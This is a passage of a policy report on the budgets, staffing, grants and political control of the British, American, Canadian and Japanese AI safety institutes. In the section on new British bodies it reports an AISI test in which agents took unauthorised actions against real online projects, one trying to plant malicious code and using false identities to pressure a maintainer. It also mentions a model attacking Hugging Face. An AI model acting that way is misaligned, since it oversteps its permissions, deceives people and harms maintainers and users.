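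Japan's institute has relied on partners more than most. The Cabinet Office reports that the national research institutes produced some of the institute's datasets and that companies such as NEC built tools for it under contract. The institute then published the results in its own name. This is a reasonable way to stretch a small budget, but the Cabinet Office judged that it had left the institute unable to build testing tools or carry out evaluations itself. The Cabinet Office blamed the shortage of staff and money.

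### Grants to outside researchers

AISI has set up three grant programmes. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, funds research on how society can withstand harms such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* (2024). AISI runs the programme with UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Applicants must be based in Britain but can work with colleagues abroad. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* puts the maximum grant at £200,000, so the full £8.5 million would pay for at least 42 projects.

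The Challenge Fund has the same maximum grant and £5 million in total, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It funds work on preventing misuse, protecting critical systems and keeping autonomous AI under human oversight.

The Alignment Project is the largest of the three and has the most partners. AISI and the Canadian institute announced it in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems act according to human values and remain under human control. Japan's Cabinet Office valued the fund at about ¥3 billion, or £15 million at the office's exchange rate. The fund has since grown to more than £27 million, including OpenAI's pledge.

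The three programmes total about £40 million ($54 million), though not all of it is AISI's own money. The US centre's appropriations for the three fiscal years to 2026 total $30 million.

Grants let AISI draw on people it could not hire, because a professor can keep a university post and civil service pay scales don't apply. But outside researchers usually lack access to unreleased models and secret information, so when a grant produces a better testing method, AISI's own staff have to apply it.

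An institute with $10 million can hardly copy this. Twenty grants of £200,000 would cost $5.4 million, and by IFP's ratios, paying for them would mean cutting about 12 of its 22 staff. Some of the remaining ten would also have to write the calls for proposals, choose the winners and check the results. The $0.8 million for contracts and grants in the budget calculation would cover three such projects. Canada avoids part of this problem by leaving its research programme to CIFAR, which already knew how to run one.

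### Whether capacity grows in proportion to money

The comparison of Britain and the United States suggests that staff numbers grow roughly in line with budgets. What the staff can do is less closely tied to the budget.

Japan and the United States show most clearly that institutes of similar size can do very different work. Japan's institute has 31 people and the US centre has about 30, according to the Cabinet Office's figures. Yet the US centre tests the most advanced models, while the Japanese institute has mostly written guides for companies. The staff's backgrounds and roles explain part of the difference. Some of the Japanese staff also hold posts at other agencies. The American staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The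 centre's proximity to the AI companies must also help.

Small teams often get strong results in this field. The anthrax test took four testers, and AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

A small centre that covers many subjects can put only a few people on each. The US centre can afford 22 staff. If four of them handle management and administration, the other 18 allow three people each for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, agent security, foreign models and standards, and one resignation removes a third of a team. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had already had departures. The White House was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Those three would be about a tenth of the centre's staff.

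IFP estimates that a centre needs at least $26 million a year to contribute meaningfully, which by IFP's own ratios means about 57 people. By that standard, the US centre and every other institute with a budget near $10 million are too small. But IFP based its estimate on the long list of tasks in the Trump administration's AI plan, and it was arguing for a larger budget. An institute that focused on one subject, such as biological weapons, could do serious work with far fewer people.

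Above the minimum, how much an institute can do with extra money depends on how fast it can grow. Japan's supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside ¥8.8 billion, about $59 million, to strengthen its institute. This was 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget, but the staff target for the following year only doubled, to 60. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for part of this work, has the institute pay private companies to produce guides, datasets and testing tools. Contracting lets the institute spend money quickly, but much of the experience stays with the contractors.

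AI may change how much institutes need to spend on computing. AISI now expects its researchers to be able to direct AI agents and check their work. If agents take over much of the programming and the first reading of results, each employee will be able to run more tests and will need a larger budget for models. The 8 per cent that IFP allows for computing would then be too low, and an institute that could not hire enough people could at least put its money to use on computing.

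If AISI's extra £120 million lasts three years, £40 million a year would pay for about 156 more people at the ratios used here. AISI and the taskforce before it took 29 months to reach 200 staff, a net gain of about seven a month. At that rate, filling the new posts would take almost two of the three years.

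## Multi-year commitments in the United Kingdom and Canada

AISI would need almost two years to fill the posts its extra money could pay for, so it needs that money guaranteed for longer. Britain and Canada have both promised their institutes several years of funding at once, whereas the US centre depends on a new appropriation every year.

### What a known budget permits

An institute that knows its budget only until next spring has to be careful about offering permanent contracts. AISI's four-year settlement came in June 2025, after it had advertised temporary posts and before it advertised a permanent one. The timing suggests that secure funding made permanent posts easier to offer, though a young institute might have made the change anyway.

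Long-running research also benefits from multi-year funding. A method of keeping an AI system under human control may work on this year's models but fail on next year's, and researchers can find that out only by repeating the experiment. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. Such a report needs the same measurements every year. If testing stopped for a year, AISI might never fill the gap, because companies retire old models.

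Suppliers of computing usually charge less per hour to customers who commit to several years. At a 30 per cent discount, £4 million a year would buy computing that costs £5.7 million at the ordinary price. In return, the institute takes the risk that better chips will come out before the contract ends.

For grants, a multi-year commitment mainly lets an institute start projects sooner. Suppose an institute has £3 million a year for grants and wants to support three-year projects that cost £100,000 a year each. If it can't count on next year's money, it has to set aside the full £300,000 for each project at the start, so it can begin only ten projects a year and won't have 30 running until the third year. If it is promised three years of money, it can start all 30 in the first year.

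Partners also plan ahead. A company that lets outsiders test its models has to assign engineers to help them, and a government that joins a shared research fund wants to know that the other members will still be paying in the fund's third year. AISI and the Canadian institute both had funding for several years ahead when they set up the Alignment Project. It is harder to show that secure funding improves access to models. DSIT reports that AISI has access agreements with the major developers, but eight developers had already agreed at Bletchley Park in 2023 to cooperate, before AISI had any multi-year settlement.

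### AISI's funding from 2023 to 2026

The Frontier AI Taskforce received £100 million in 2023, with no commitment to further funding. That November, ministers promised to maintain the new institute's funding for the rest of the decade. Sunak's government lost the July 2024 election, and the promise did not bind the incoming Labour government. Labour kept the institute and gave it more than the roughly £50 million a year that CSIS had reported in 2024.

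The spending review of June 2025 allocated the £240 million. Civil Service World reported that it was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and using AI. DSIT did not publish the yearly figures, £66 million and then £60 million a year, until October 2025, halfway through the first of those years.

DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a revised budget for Parliament, soon raised the first of those figures, giving AISI £69 million for the year. It also dates AISI's establishment to the start of 2025/26 and records no research spending for the year before. AISI was more than a year old by then, so the date probably refers to the start of a new budget line. As a result, there is no official figure in the same series for earlier years.

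The increase made the cut that followed larger. DSIT (2026) told Parliament in a May 2026 memorandum that AISI's budget for 2026/27 was £9 million, or 13 per cent, lower than the previous year's. Its only explanation was that this was in line with the spending review. The lower budget took effect in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

A long settlement can include increases. DSIT plans to raise the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and says it will look for chances to add more. AISI's settlement is flat, so ministers in 2025 meant to keep the institute going but not to expand it.

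### What £60 million will buy by 2029/30

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, expects consumer prices to rise by 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown*. Its previous forecasts were 2.3 and 2 per cent. *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (Hall-Strutt, 2026), a summary on the OBR's website, attributes the higher inflation to energy prices. The OBR expects inflation to return to 2 per cent by the third quarter of 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Iran War To Keep UK Inflation High and Economic Growth Weak*.

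The table assumes inflation of 2.3 per cent for 2028 as a whole and 2 per cent after that. It converts the calendar-year forecasts to financial years, which run from April to March, and leaves out the extra £120 million.

| Financial year | AISI's budget | Worth in 2025/26 prices | Budget needed to keep pace with 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £69m | £69m | £69m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.2m | £71.2m |
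| 2027/28 | £60m | £56.4m | £73.4m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £55.2m | £75.0m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £54.1m | £76.5m |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £224m | £296m |

By 2029/30, £60 million will buy about what £54 million bought in 2025/26, which is 22 per cent less than AISI had that year. The cut to £60 million accounts for 13 percentage points of the fall, and rising prices account for the rest.

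The recent jump in inflation makes little difference to the budget's real value. In 2026/27 prices, the last year's £60 million is worth £55.8 million on the new forecasts, only £0.7 million less than if inflation had stayed at 2 per cent. Most of the loss would have happened anyway, because the budget doesn't rise with prices.

At the ratios used for the staffing estimates, £60 million pays for about 233 people in 2026/27. If every cost rises with consumer prices, the same sum will pay for 217 in 2029/30. Costs may rise faster than consumer prices for a body that competes with AI companies for staff. If they rise by 4 per cent a year, it will pay for 207.

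### The October 2026 Budget

The extra £120 million reverses this decline. HM Treasury said the money would support AISI's testing and research, including work on technical standards. The same announcement includes £23 million "over the next three years" for the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth, but gives no period for AISI's funding.

DSIT lists AISI under research and development, which it counts as capital spending even when the money pays researchers' salaries. Since capital budgets run to 2029/30, this suggests that the funding is spread over three years, at £100 million a year.

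Nearly half of the £120 million offsets a planned cut in real terms. AISI would have needed about £296 million over the four years to maintain its 2025/26 budget after inflation, £56 million more than DSIT had planned. The remaining £64 million is real growth. At £100 million, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £90 million in 2025/26 prices, 31 per cent more than AISI had in 2025/26.

If the extra money then ran out and the underlying budget stayed at £60 million, AISI would lose 40 per cent of its funding in one year. If it had spent the extra money on permanent staff, it would have to dismiss many of them. A careful manager would therefore put part of the money into grants, computing and temporary posts, which are easier to end. The same sum would buy more lasting capacity if it were added permanently to the yearly budget.

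### Whether the new bodies add to AISI's role or divide it

The Budget also funded several bodies that will work in areas close to AISI's. techUK puts the total package for AI security at more than £415 million, and AISI's share of that is 29 per cent.

The largest newcomer is the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million and a promise of model credits from two companies. HM Treasury wants it to use AI to detect and track biological threats. In AISI's biological work, testers instead try to find out what a chatbot would tell someone who wanted to make anthrax. But the lab is also meant to identify risks that more powerful AI systems could create, and the government had not yet given details of its remit when it announced the lab, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. If the remit includes testing models, the two bodies will do some of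 the same work.

techUK welcomed a separate lab because AI biosecurity is such a specific field that it needs its own specialists. That is a reasonable argument, but it also means that there are few such specialists to hire. A lab with £100 million could easily recruit some of them from AISI.

The National Agentic Security Unit comes closest to AISI's existing work. Professional Security says it will both investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. In July 2026, AISI tested advanced agents on a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real online projects and people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.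 AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how ordinary products behave.

That episode is a good argument for a separate unit, because AISI ran the tests in which the agents misbehaved, and a body shouldn't be the only one to investigate its own accidents. The unit will still need people who can read an agent's records and work out why it broke its limits. AISI already employs such people, so Britain will pay for the same skill twice unless the two bodies share staff or data.

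The £70 million vulnerability centre at the National Cyber Security Centre overlaps less with AISI's work. It will use AI tools to look for weak points in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. AISI can tell the centre what attackers' models can do, and the centre can find the systems attackers would target.

Together the new bodies seem to add more than they take away, since most will act on threats that AISI only measures. They could still weaken AISI's position as the first place companies and ministers go. A developer may soon get requests from three British bodies for access to the same model, and each will give ministers its own advice. For now, AISI has the advantage of its existing access agreements.

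### Canada's five-year package

Canada's commitment of C$50 million over five years is smaller, and more than half of it goes to CIFAR. That leaves C$4.6 million a year for the government. If a government tester costs C$200,000 a year with overheads, this would pay for 23 testers and nothing else. Spending 30 per cent of the money on computing, contracts and travel would leave enough for 16.

Inflation also reduces what the total can buy. If the money is spread evenly and inflation is 2 per cent a year, the C$10 million for the fifth year will buy what C$9.2 million bought in the first. Unlike Britain, Canada has not topped up its package.

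The package runs for five years from 2024, and its end in 2029 will affect decisions well before then. In its last years, five-year funding offers little more security than an annual budget. A scientist who joined in 2024 could expect five years of funding, but one who joins in 2027 can count on only two. If CIFAR awards a three-year grant in 2027, the project will outlast the package, so CIFAR will have to set aside the final year's money in advance or hope for a renewal.

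The Canadian government called the C$50 million "initial", which allows for a renewal but does not promise one. If the funding were not renewed, CIFAR, which existed long before the institute, could continue some of the research with other money, as could the universities it supports. The government's own testers would probably move to other public posts or to companies, and the state would lose the skills it had built up. Giving more than half of the money to CIFAR makes the research more likely to survive, but leaves the government with a smaller testing team in the meantime.

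### How firm the British commitment is

Parliament still votes every year on the money set out in the spending review. A government with a majority can expect to win that vote, so British ministers can plan several years ahead with some confidence. But Parliament votes on totals for the whole department, and AISI's £60 million is 0.4 per cent of the £15.2 billion in capital spending that DSIT requested for 2026/27. DSIT notes in its memorandum that its table of research budgets, which includes AISI, is not a firm spending commitment, and that ministers may move spare money between programmes during the year.

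A ring fence would give AISI more protection, because DSIT would need the Treasury's permission to use AISI's savings elsewhere. DSIT reported in its Supplementary Estimate that it was discussing new ring fences with the Treasury. The ring fences listed in the May 2026 memorandum cover depreciation and financial transactions such as loans and investments, but not AISI.

Budgets without such protection can change greatly within a year. DSIT reduced its planned 2025/26 research spending for the Office for Life Sciences from £129 million to £22.3 million. The difference went to other public bodies, including the main research funder, so the research may not have suffered. A body that pays salaries from its budget could not cope with a change of that size.

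A later government can reopen the whole settlement. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) already refers to a "10 Year Plan" and to the next spending review. A general election is due by August 2029, so a new government could be in office for much of the plan's last year. LBC also reported that the margin by which the government expects to meet its borrowing rule in 2029/30 has shrunk from £26 billion to £15 billion, and Hall-Strutt calls the margin small compared with the risks around the forecast. Closing AISI would add only 0.4 per cent to that margin, so the government is unlikely to single it out, but an equal percentage cut across all programmes would still reduce its budget.

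AISI has no statutory footing either, as it is a directorate of DSIT. DSIT's annual report lists the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council as functionally independent parts of the department, but not AISI. Ministers absorbed two executive agencies into the department, Building Digital UK in November 2025 and the UK Space Agency in April 2026, and merging AISI with another directorate would be even simpler.

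A minister can also change what the budget pays for without changing its size. Kyle did this in February 2025 by removing bias and freedom of speech from AISI's work. In December 2025, under a new secretary of state, DSIT replaced its own priorities midway through the financial year. An act of parliament could protect AISI's existence and purpose without giving it any power over companies.

### The Treasury's case for flexibility

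AISI has gained from having a budget that could be changed. The spending review set the budget in June 2025, and 16 months later ministers raised it by half of the four-year total, partly because they had not promised all the money to something else. DSIT's smaller increase in 2025/26, from £66 million to £69 million, also came from changing a published plan.

The department has less room for such changes than its size suggests. The National Audit Office (2025), which checks public spending, found that long-term contracts DSIT cannot cancel take up £21.7 billion, or 34 per cent of its allocation from 2025/26 to 2028/29. Each further guarantee leaves less money for new problems. A long-term funding commitment would have been especially risky in 2023, when nobody knew how governments should test AI models or what the tests would cost.

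Rigid budgets can also leave money unspent. In 2024/25, DSIT spent £735.5 million less than Parliament had approved, according to the National Audit Office. DSIT now wants to move money from programmes that fall behind to those that do well, and to carry some of it into later years when a project is late. Carrying money forward might help AISI. If it cannot hire fast enough to spend its first £100 million budget, it would be better off keeping the remainder for later years than rushing to commit it to contracts before the end of March.

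The Treasury also has a good reason to make departments justify existing programmes. The 2025 spending review was the first zero-based review in nearly 18 years, according to the UK government, which means departments had to justify their whole budgets, including existing spending. AISI received £240 million in that review, which is better evidence of political support than a renewal without scrutiny would have been.

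DSIT can delay a building or a round of grants by a year without much harm, but testers who leave because their jobs look uncertain may not come back. This is an argument for guaranteeing the part of AISI's budget that pays its core staff and leaving the rest open to review. Even ring-fencing the whole £60 million would tie up only 0.4 per cent of DSIT's capital budget. The Treasury could fairly reply that the same argument applies to every small programme, and that enough small guarantees would add up to another third of the budget that it cannot reallocate.

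## Annual votes and political control in the United States

The US centre has two separate sources of insecurity. Congress usually decides its yearly budget late, and the executive branch chooses who runs it and what it publishes. In 2026 the centre kept the same appropriation but lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments.

### How the centre gets its $10 million

The president first asks Congress for money for the fiscal year starting on 1 October, but Congress often ignores the request. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $67.4 billion for the departments and science agencies funded in the same bill as NIST, 18 per cent less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $83.0 billion. The final sum was $82.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview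 of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each write their own version of this bill and explain in an accompanying document what the money is for. When the two chambers agree on a text, they publish a joint explanatory statement with it. The law gives NIST one sum for its research account, and the statement sets out how much of it Congress expects NIST to spend on particular programmes, including the centre. The statement is generally not legally binding, but agencies follow it because the same committees will decide their next budget.

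The House passed the fiscal 2026 bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill*. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year. Congress rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. But it did not increase the centre's funding, which stayed at $10 million.

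According to the statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through the centre. The $55 million covers all of NIST's AI work, and at least $45 million of it is for work outside the centre, so a report that gives $55 million as the centre's budget is wrong.

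The $55 million for NIST's AI work is a minimum, while the $10 million for the centre is a maximum. NIST could therefore follow both instructions by spending $60 million on AI and only $6 million of it on the centre. Even ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for more NIST funding, wrongly described the minimum as "up to" $55 million.

### The loan from the Technology Modernization Fund

The $10 million that the Technology Modernization Fund awarded the centre in 2024 came outside this yearly process. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* describes the fund's general repayment rules. In February 2024 the General Services Administration, which manages the fund, began requiring agencies to repay at least half of any new investment. In May 2025 it began to favour full repayment, with exceptions for urgent cybersecurity and technology projects.

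Under the 2024 minimum, the centre would owe $5 million, or $1 million a year over five years, compared with $2 million a year under full repayment. The lower figure is plausible because the award came before the stricter policy, but the fund can agree separate terms for each project.

Unlike an appropriation, the loan doesn't need a new vote in Congress each year once the fund has awarded it. That makes it useful for a project such as a testing system, which can take more than a year to build. It is less suitable for permanent salaries.

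The centre can't count on another loan of this size. Congress gave the whole fund only $5 million for fiscal 2026, and the House and Senate committees have proposed the same for 2027. The fund can also lend out what other agencies repay, but it has invested in projects at 34 agencies, many of which have old computer systems to replace.

### Where the fiscal 2027 budget stands

The administration asked for much less for NIST in fiscal 2027, and the House and Senate appropriations committees have also proposed cuts. The table compares these proposals with the current year. The figures for the president's request come from the Congressional Research Service, and the House figures come from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report*. The Senate figure comes from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and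 Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary that doesn't mention the centre. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

| | NIST in total | NIST research account | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, enacted | $1,847m | $1,249m | Up to $10m |
| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $854m | $729m | – |
| Fiscal 2027, House committee | $1,300m | $1,000m | Up to $15m |
| Fiscal 2027, Senate committee draft | $1,100m | – | – |

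The House committee would raise the centre's maximum funding by half, to $15 million, while cutting NIST's total budget by 30 per cent. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) had urged House appropriators in April 2026 to fund NIST's AI work in full. The extra $5 million partly meets that request, but NIST would have to use some of the $15 million for new grants on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify where they are. The committee did not say how much. If the grants cost $5 million, the centre would have no more for its own staff and tests than it has now.

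The committee also wants guidance on the risks of open-source AI models and a security framework for AI systems in federal agencies, each within 180 days. At the ratios used for the staffing estimates, an extra $5 million would pay for about 11 people if none of it went to grants, and some of them would write these documents instead of testing models.

Of the $1 billion for NIST's research account, $275 million would go to local projects that members of Congress have chosen. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, that leaves $725 million for NIST's own programmes, slightly less than the president requested for the account. A NIST director facing that budget pressure might well give the centre less than the maximum.

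The House committee approved its bill only 32 to 28 on 13 May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The previous year's final bill had far broader support, so the House version will probably change before it becomes law.

The Senate was slower, and its Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill text and explanatory statement on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. The text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was a draft for the committee to debate and amend. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields of research that the bill supports at NIST and two other agencies. General support for AI research does not guarantee support for the centre, as the fiscal 2026 wording shows.

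### What a stopgap does to the centre

Congress passed a continuing resolution instead of a full budget. Trump signed it on 2 September, and it lasts until 11 December 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*). It keeps spending largely at fiscal 2026 levels (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). At $10 million a year, the centre gets about $27,000 a day, or roughly $2 million over the stopgap period.

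By the end of November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. Most negotiators expected another stopgap but disagreed about how long it should last. The White House suggested 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, while Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, preferred February. The main dispute was over money for the war in Iran. On 2 December the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said there was still plenty of time for an agreement, according to *With Nine Days Until Deadline, Jeffries Says Shutdown Can Be Avoided* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

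A stopgap until 31 March would give the centre about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year. If Congress then approved the full $15 million, the centre would have $10 million for the second half, twice as much as for the first. But it could hardly offer jobs in November on the assumption that Congress would approve the increase. If Congress instead extended the stopgap for the whole year, the centre would have $10 million for the fourth year in a row.

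Stopgap funding bills usually bar agencies from starting new programmes, which would delay the grants for chip security. Congress can make exceptions, called anomalies, and the White House sent it a list of requests in November. Those reported in the press included missile defence, submarines, the Artemis space programme and fighting wildfires. An extra $5 million for the centre would be tiny by comparison, but someone with influence would have to ask for it.

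Federal funding will lapse for the third time in 2026 if Congress does not pass a funding bill by the December deadline, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Agencies would then have to send home most staff whose work does not protect life or property, while AI companies would continue to release models.

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. A short stopgap funding bill would let them write the final budget, although they would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. This might help the centre, since FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, has supported a much larger sum for it.

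### Attempts to write the centre into law

Many members of Congress want to establish the centre and its duties in law. Obernolte argued in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency and that the work needed continuity, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios agreed that the centre should be established in law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength.

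In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the draft Great American AI Act, which would have authorized $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill covering the centre is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act.

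By the time the House Science Committee debated H.R. 9363 on 25 June, the sum was $20 million a year for six years. The committee approved the bill unanimously. Its chairman, Brian Babin, said he too wanted a higher figure, but that the committee should not endanger the bill's progress, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He was probably concerned about members who oppose new spending. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to restore the $100 million. Babin promised to work on the number before the bill went further.

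The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would strengthen the centre's position. The Commerce Department would have to maintain it within NIST and appoint a qualified director within three months. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Congress would receive a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages.

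The bill would also ease the pay problem by letting the department hire up to 15 scientists and other specialists outside the normal rules. It could pay them as much as the vice-president's official salary, which is above NIST's ordinary ceiling. Those posts would cover about half the staff of a 30-person centre, but only the most senior staff in the centre of more than 200 people that $100 million a year could pay for. Obernolte also proposed removing the 15-post limit, but withdrew that amendment too because nobody yet knew the right number.

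The protection would end when the law expired, five years after it took effect. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, less than three months into fiscal 2032, though the bill authorizes $20 million for that whole fiscal year. Congress would have to renew the law or rely on the executive branch to keep the centre going.

H.R. 9363 would not guarantee the money either. House appropriators have proposed up to $15 million for the first year the bill covers. If both proposals became law unchanged, the centre would be authorised to receive $20 million but would get no more than $15 million.

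In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, would also write the centre into law. The bill's text on GovInfo also covers testbeds, the facilities where researchers try out AI systems. The House and Senate would have to pass the same version before it could go to the president.

By mid-September the House had not voted on any of the 11 bills, which Obernolte then hoped to combine for a vote in December. Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version would have support in both parties. OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face gave Obernolte another argument for the centre, but it did not lead to a House vote on the bill.

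### Who controls the centre

The centre also lost two directors in 2026, which none of these budget proposals explains. In April the government hired a new director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director, so the centre has no full-time leader.

By August, the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of how safe particular AI systems were, and members of Congress were asking why. A shortage of money is an unlikely cause, since the appropriation had not fallen. The departures might have left too few people to finish and check reports, which would be a problem of capacity. Some results may have been too sensitive to publish, or senior officials may have told the centre to stop, which would be a case of political control. The public evidence does not show which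 explanation is correct.

Two former government officials told ABC News that in the autumn the administration asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CNA's report that the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials is consistent with their account. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

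Critics fear that the White House could change or hold back findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to carry out such policy. The concern is reasonable because the administration relies heavily on the companies' cooperation. In September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the government has not said how it will check that they comply. A critical report on one of the companies could embarrass the president as well as the company.

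Supporters of the change reply that closeness to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A small body inside NIST can easily be overlooked when the White House makes decisions about AI. H.R. 9363 would give the director a direct line to the National Security Council, so even members of Congress who want a lasting institution value such access.

The bill would let the director send findings to the White House, which would increase the centre's influence without obviously threatening its independence. Under informal reporting, the White House can also give the centre instructions with no public record of what it asked for, so this arrangement could either increase the centre's influence or threaten its independence.

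So far there is little sign of the extra money. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's budget by more than half, but it came before the new reporting arrangement, so it is weak evidence against the supporters' case. The request for fiscal 2028, normally due in February 2027, will be a better test because the White House could use it to ask for a stronger centre.

The White House has proposed a budget rule that, according to DeLauro, would give political appointees much more power over federal money. She wants any final budget agreement to block it. If the rule took effect as she describes, the executive, which already controls the centre's leadership, would also gain some of Congress's control over its money.

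Establishing the centre in law would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. H.R. 9363 does not give the director a fixed term or set conditions for dismissal. Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so a halt like the present one would be legal. A law would still be useful because it would make the centre harder to abolish or repurpose, but it would leave day-to-day control with the executive branch.

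Congress could go further at little cost by giving the director a fixed term, or by requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each assessment unless it had a specific security reason to withhold it. Even if H.R. 9363 never passed, appropriators could use the explanatory statement to ask for regular publication.

### Effects on hiring, output and trust

The centre's staff losses, leadership vacancy and recruitment trouble are documented, and Kratsios attributed the recruitment trouble to pay. Late budgets and political interference could plausibly deter candidates too, although this is an inference. A scientist moving from an AI company to the centre would have to accept a lower salary, a budget that Congress may not settle until spring and a director who may not stay, and better pay would help only with the salary.

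The job of director may now be the hardest to fill, because candidates would know that one recent director lasted days and the next a few months. Without a permanent director, other decisions become harder, such as which new tests to build or whether to promise a researcher a team. There are no published figures on how many candidates have turned the centre down, so the size of the effect on hiring is unknown.

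The documented change in the centre's output is that it stopped publishing. It had previously released a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. It is uncertain whether the centre also tests less than it did. It may still be sending its results to the companies and to other parts of government, which could act on them.

Even if testing continues in full, the halt removes one way of influencing companies. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Buyers can then choose safer cars, which gives manufacturers a reason to make them. A hospital choosing between two AI models cannot use assessments that are not published.

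H.R. 9363 could unintentionally lead the centre to publish detailed criticism of Chinese models and much less about American ones. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information that the company had shared with it. When it tests a Chinese model that anyone can download, it needs nothing from the developer and so has less to keep confidential. The rule has a good purpose, since companies that volunteer their secrets need some assurance, but publishing a summary of every test would reduce the imbalance.

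There is less evidence about trust. Critics have publicly voiced concern and members of Congress have asked for an explanation, but there is no similar evidence that AI companies have lost confidence in the centre. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and ARI says AI companies signed a letter it organised supporting more funding for NIST. Companies may value the centre's expertise, or prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

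Future reports probably pose the larger risk to trust. If the centre resumes publication with a favourable assessment of an American model, outsiders will wonder whether the White House saw it first and whether less favourable ones exist, even if the testers did excellent work. A bigger budget would not remove that suspicion, but publishing the assessments held back in 2026, with reasons for anything left out, would help.

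## Bargaining with AI companies

Most leading Western AI developers have agreed to let AISI test their models before release, although no British law requires it. They provide the model, their engineers' time and some confidential information because they expect something in return. A larger budget improves only some of what an institute can offer them.

### What each side offers

A company has reason to accept a test if it expects that

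*faults found early + credibility + better relations with government > staff time + delay + risk of leaks or bad publicity*

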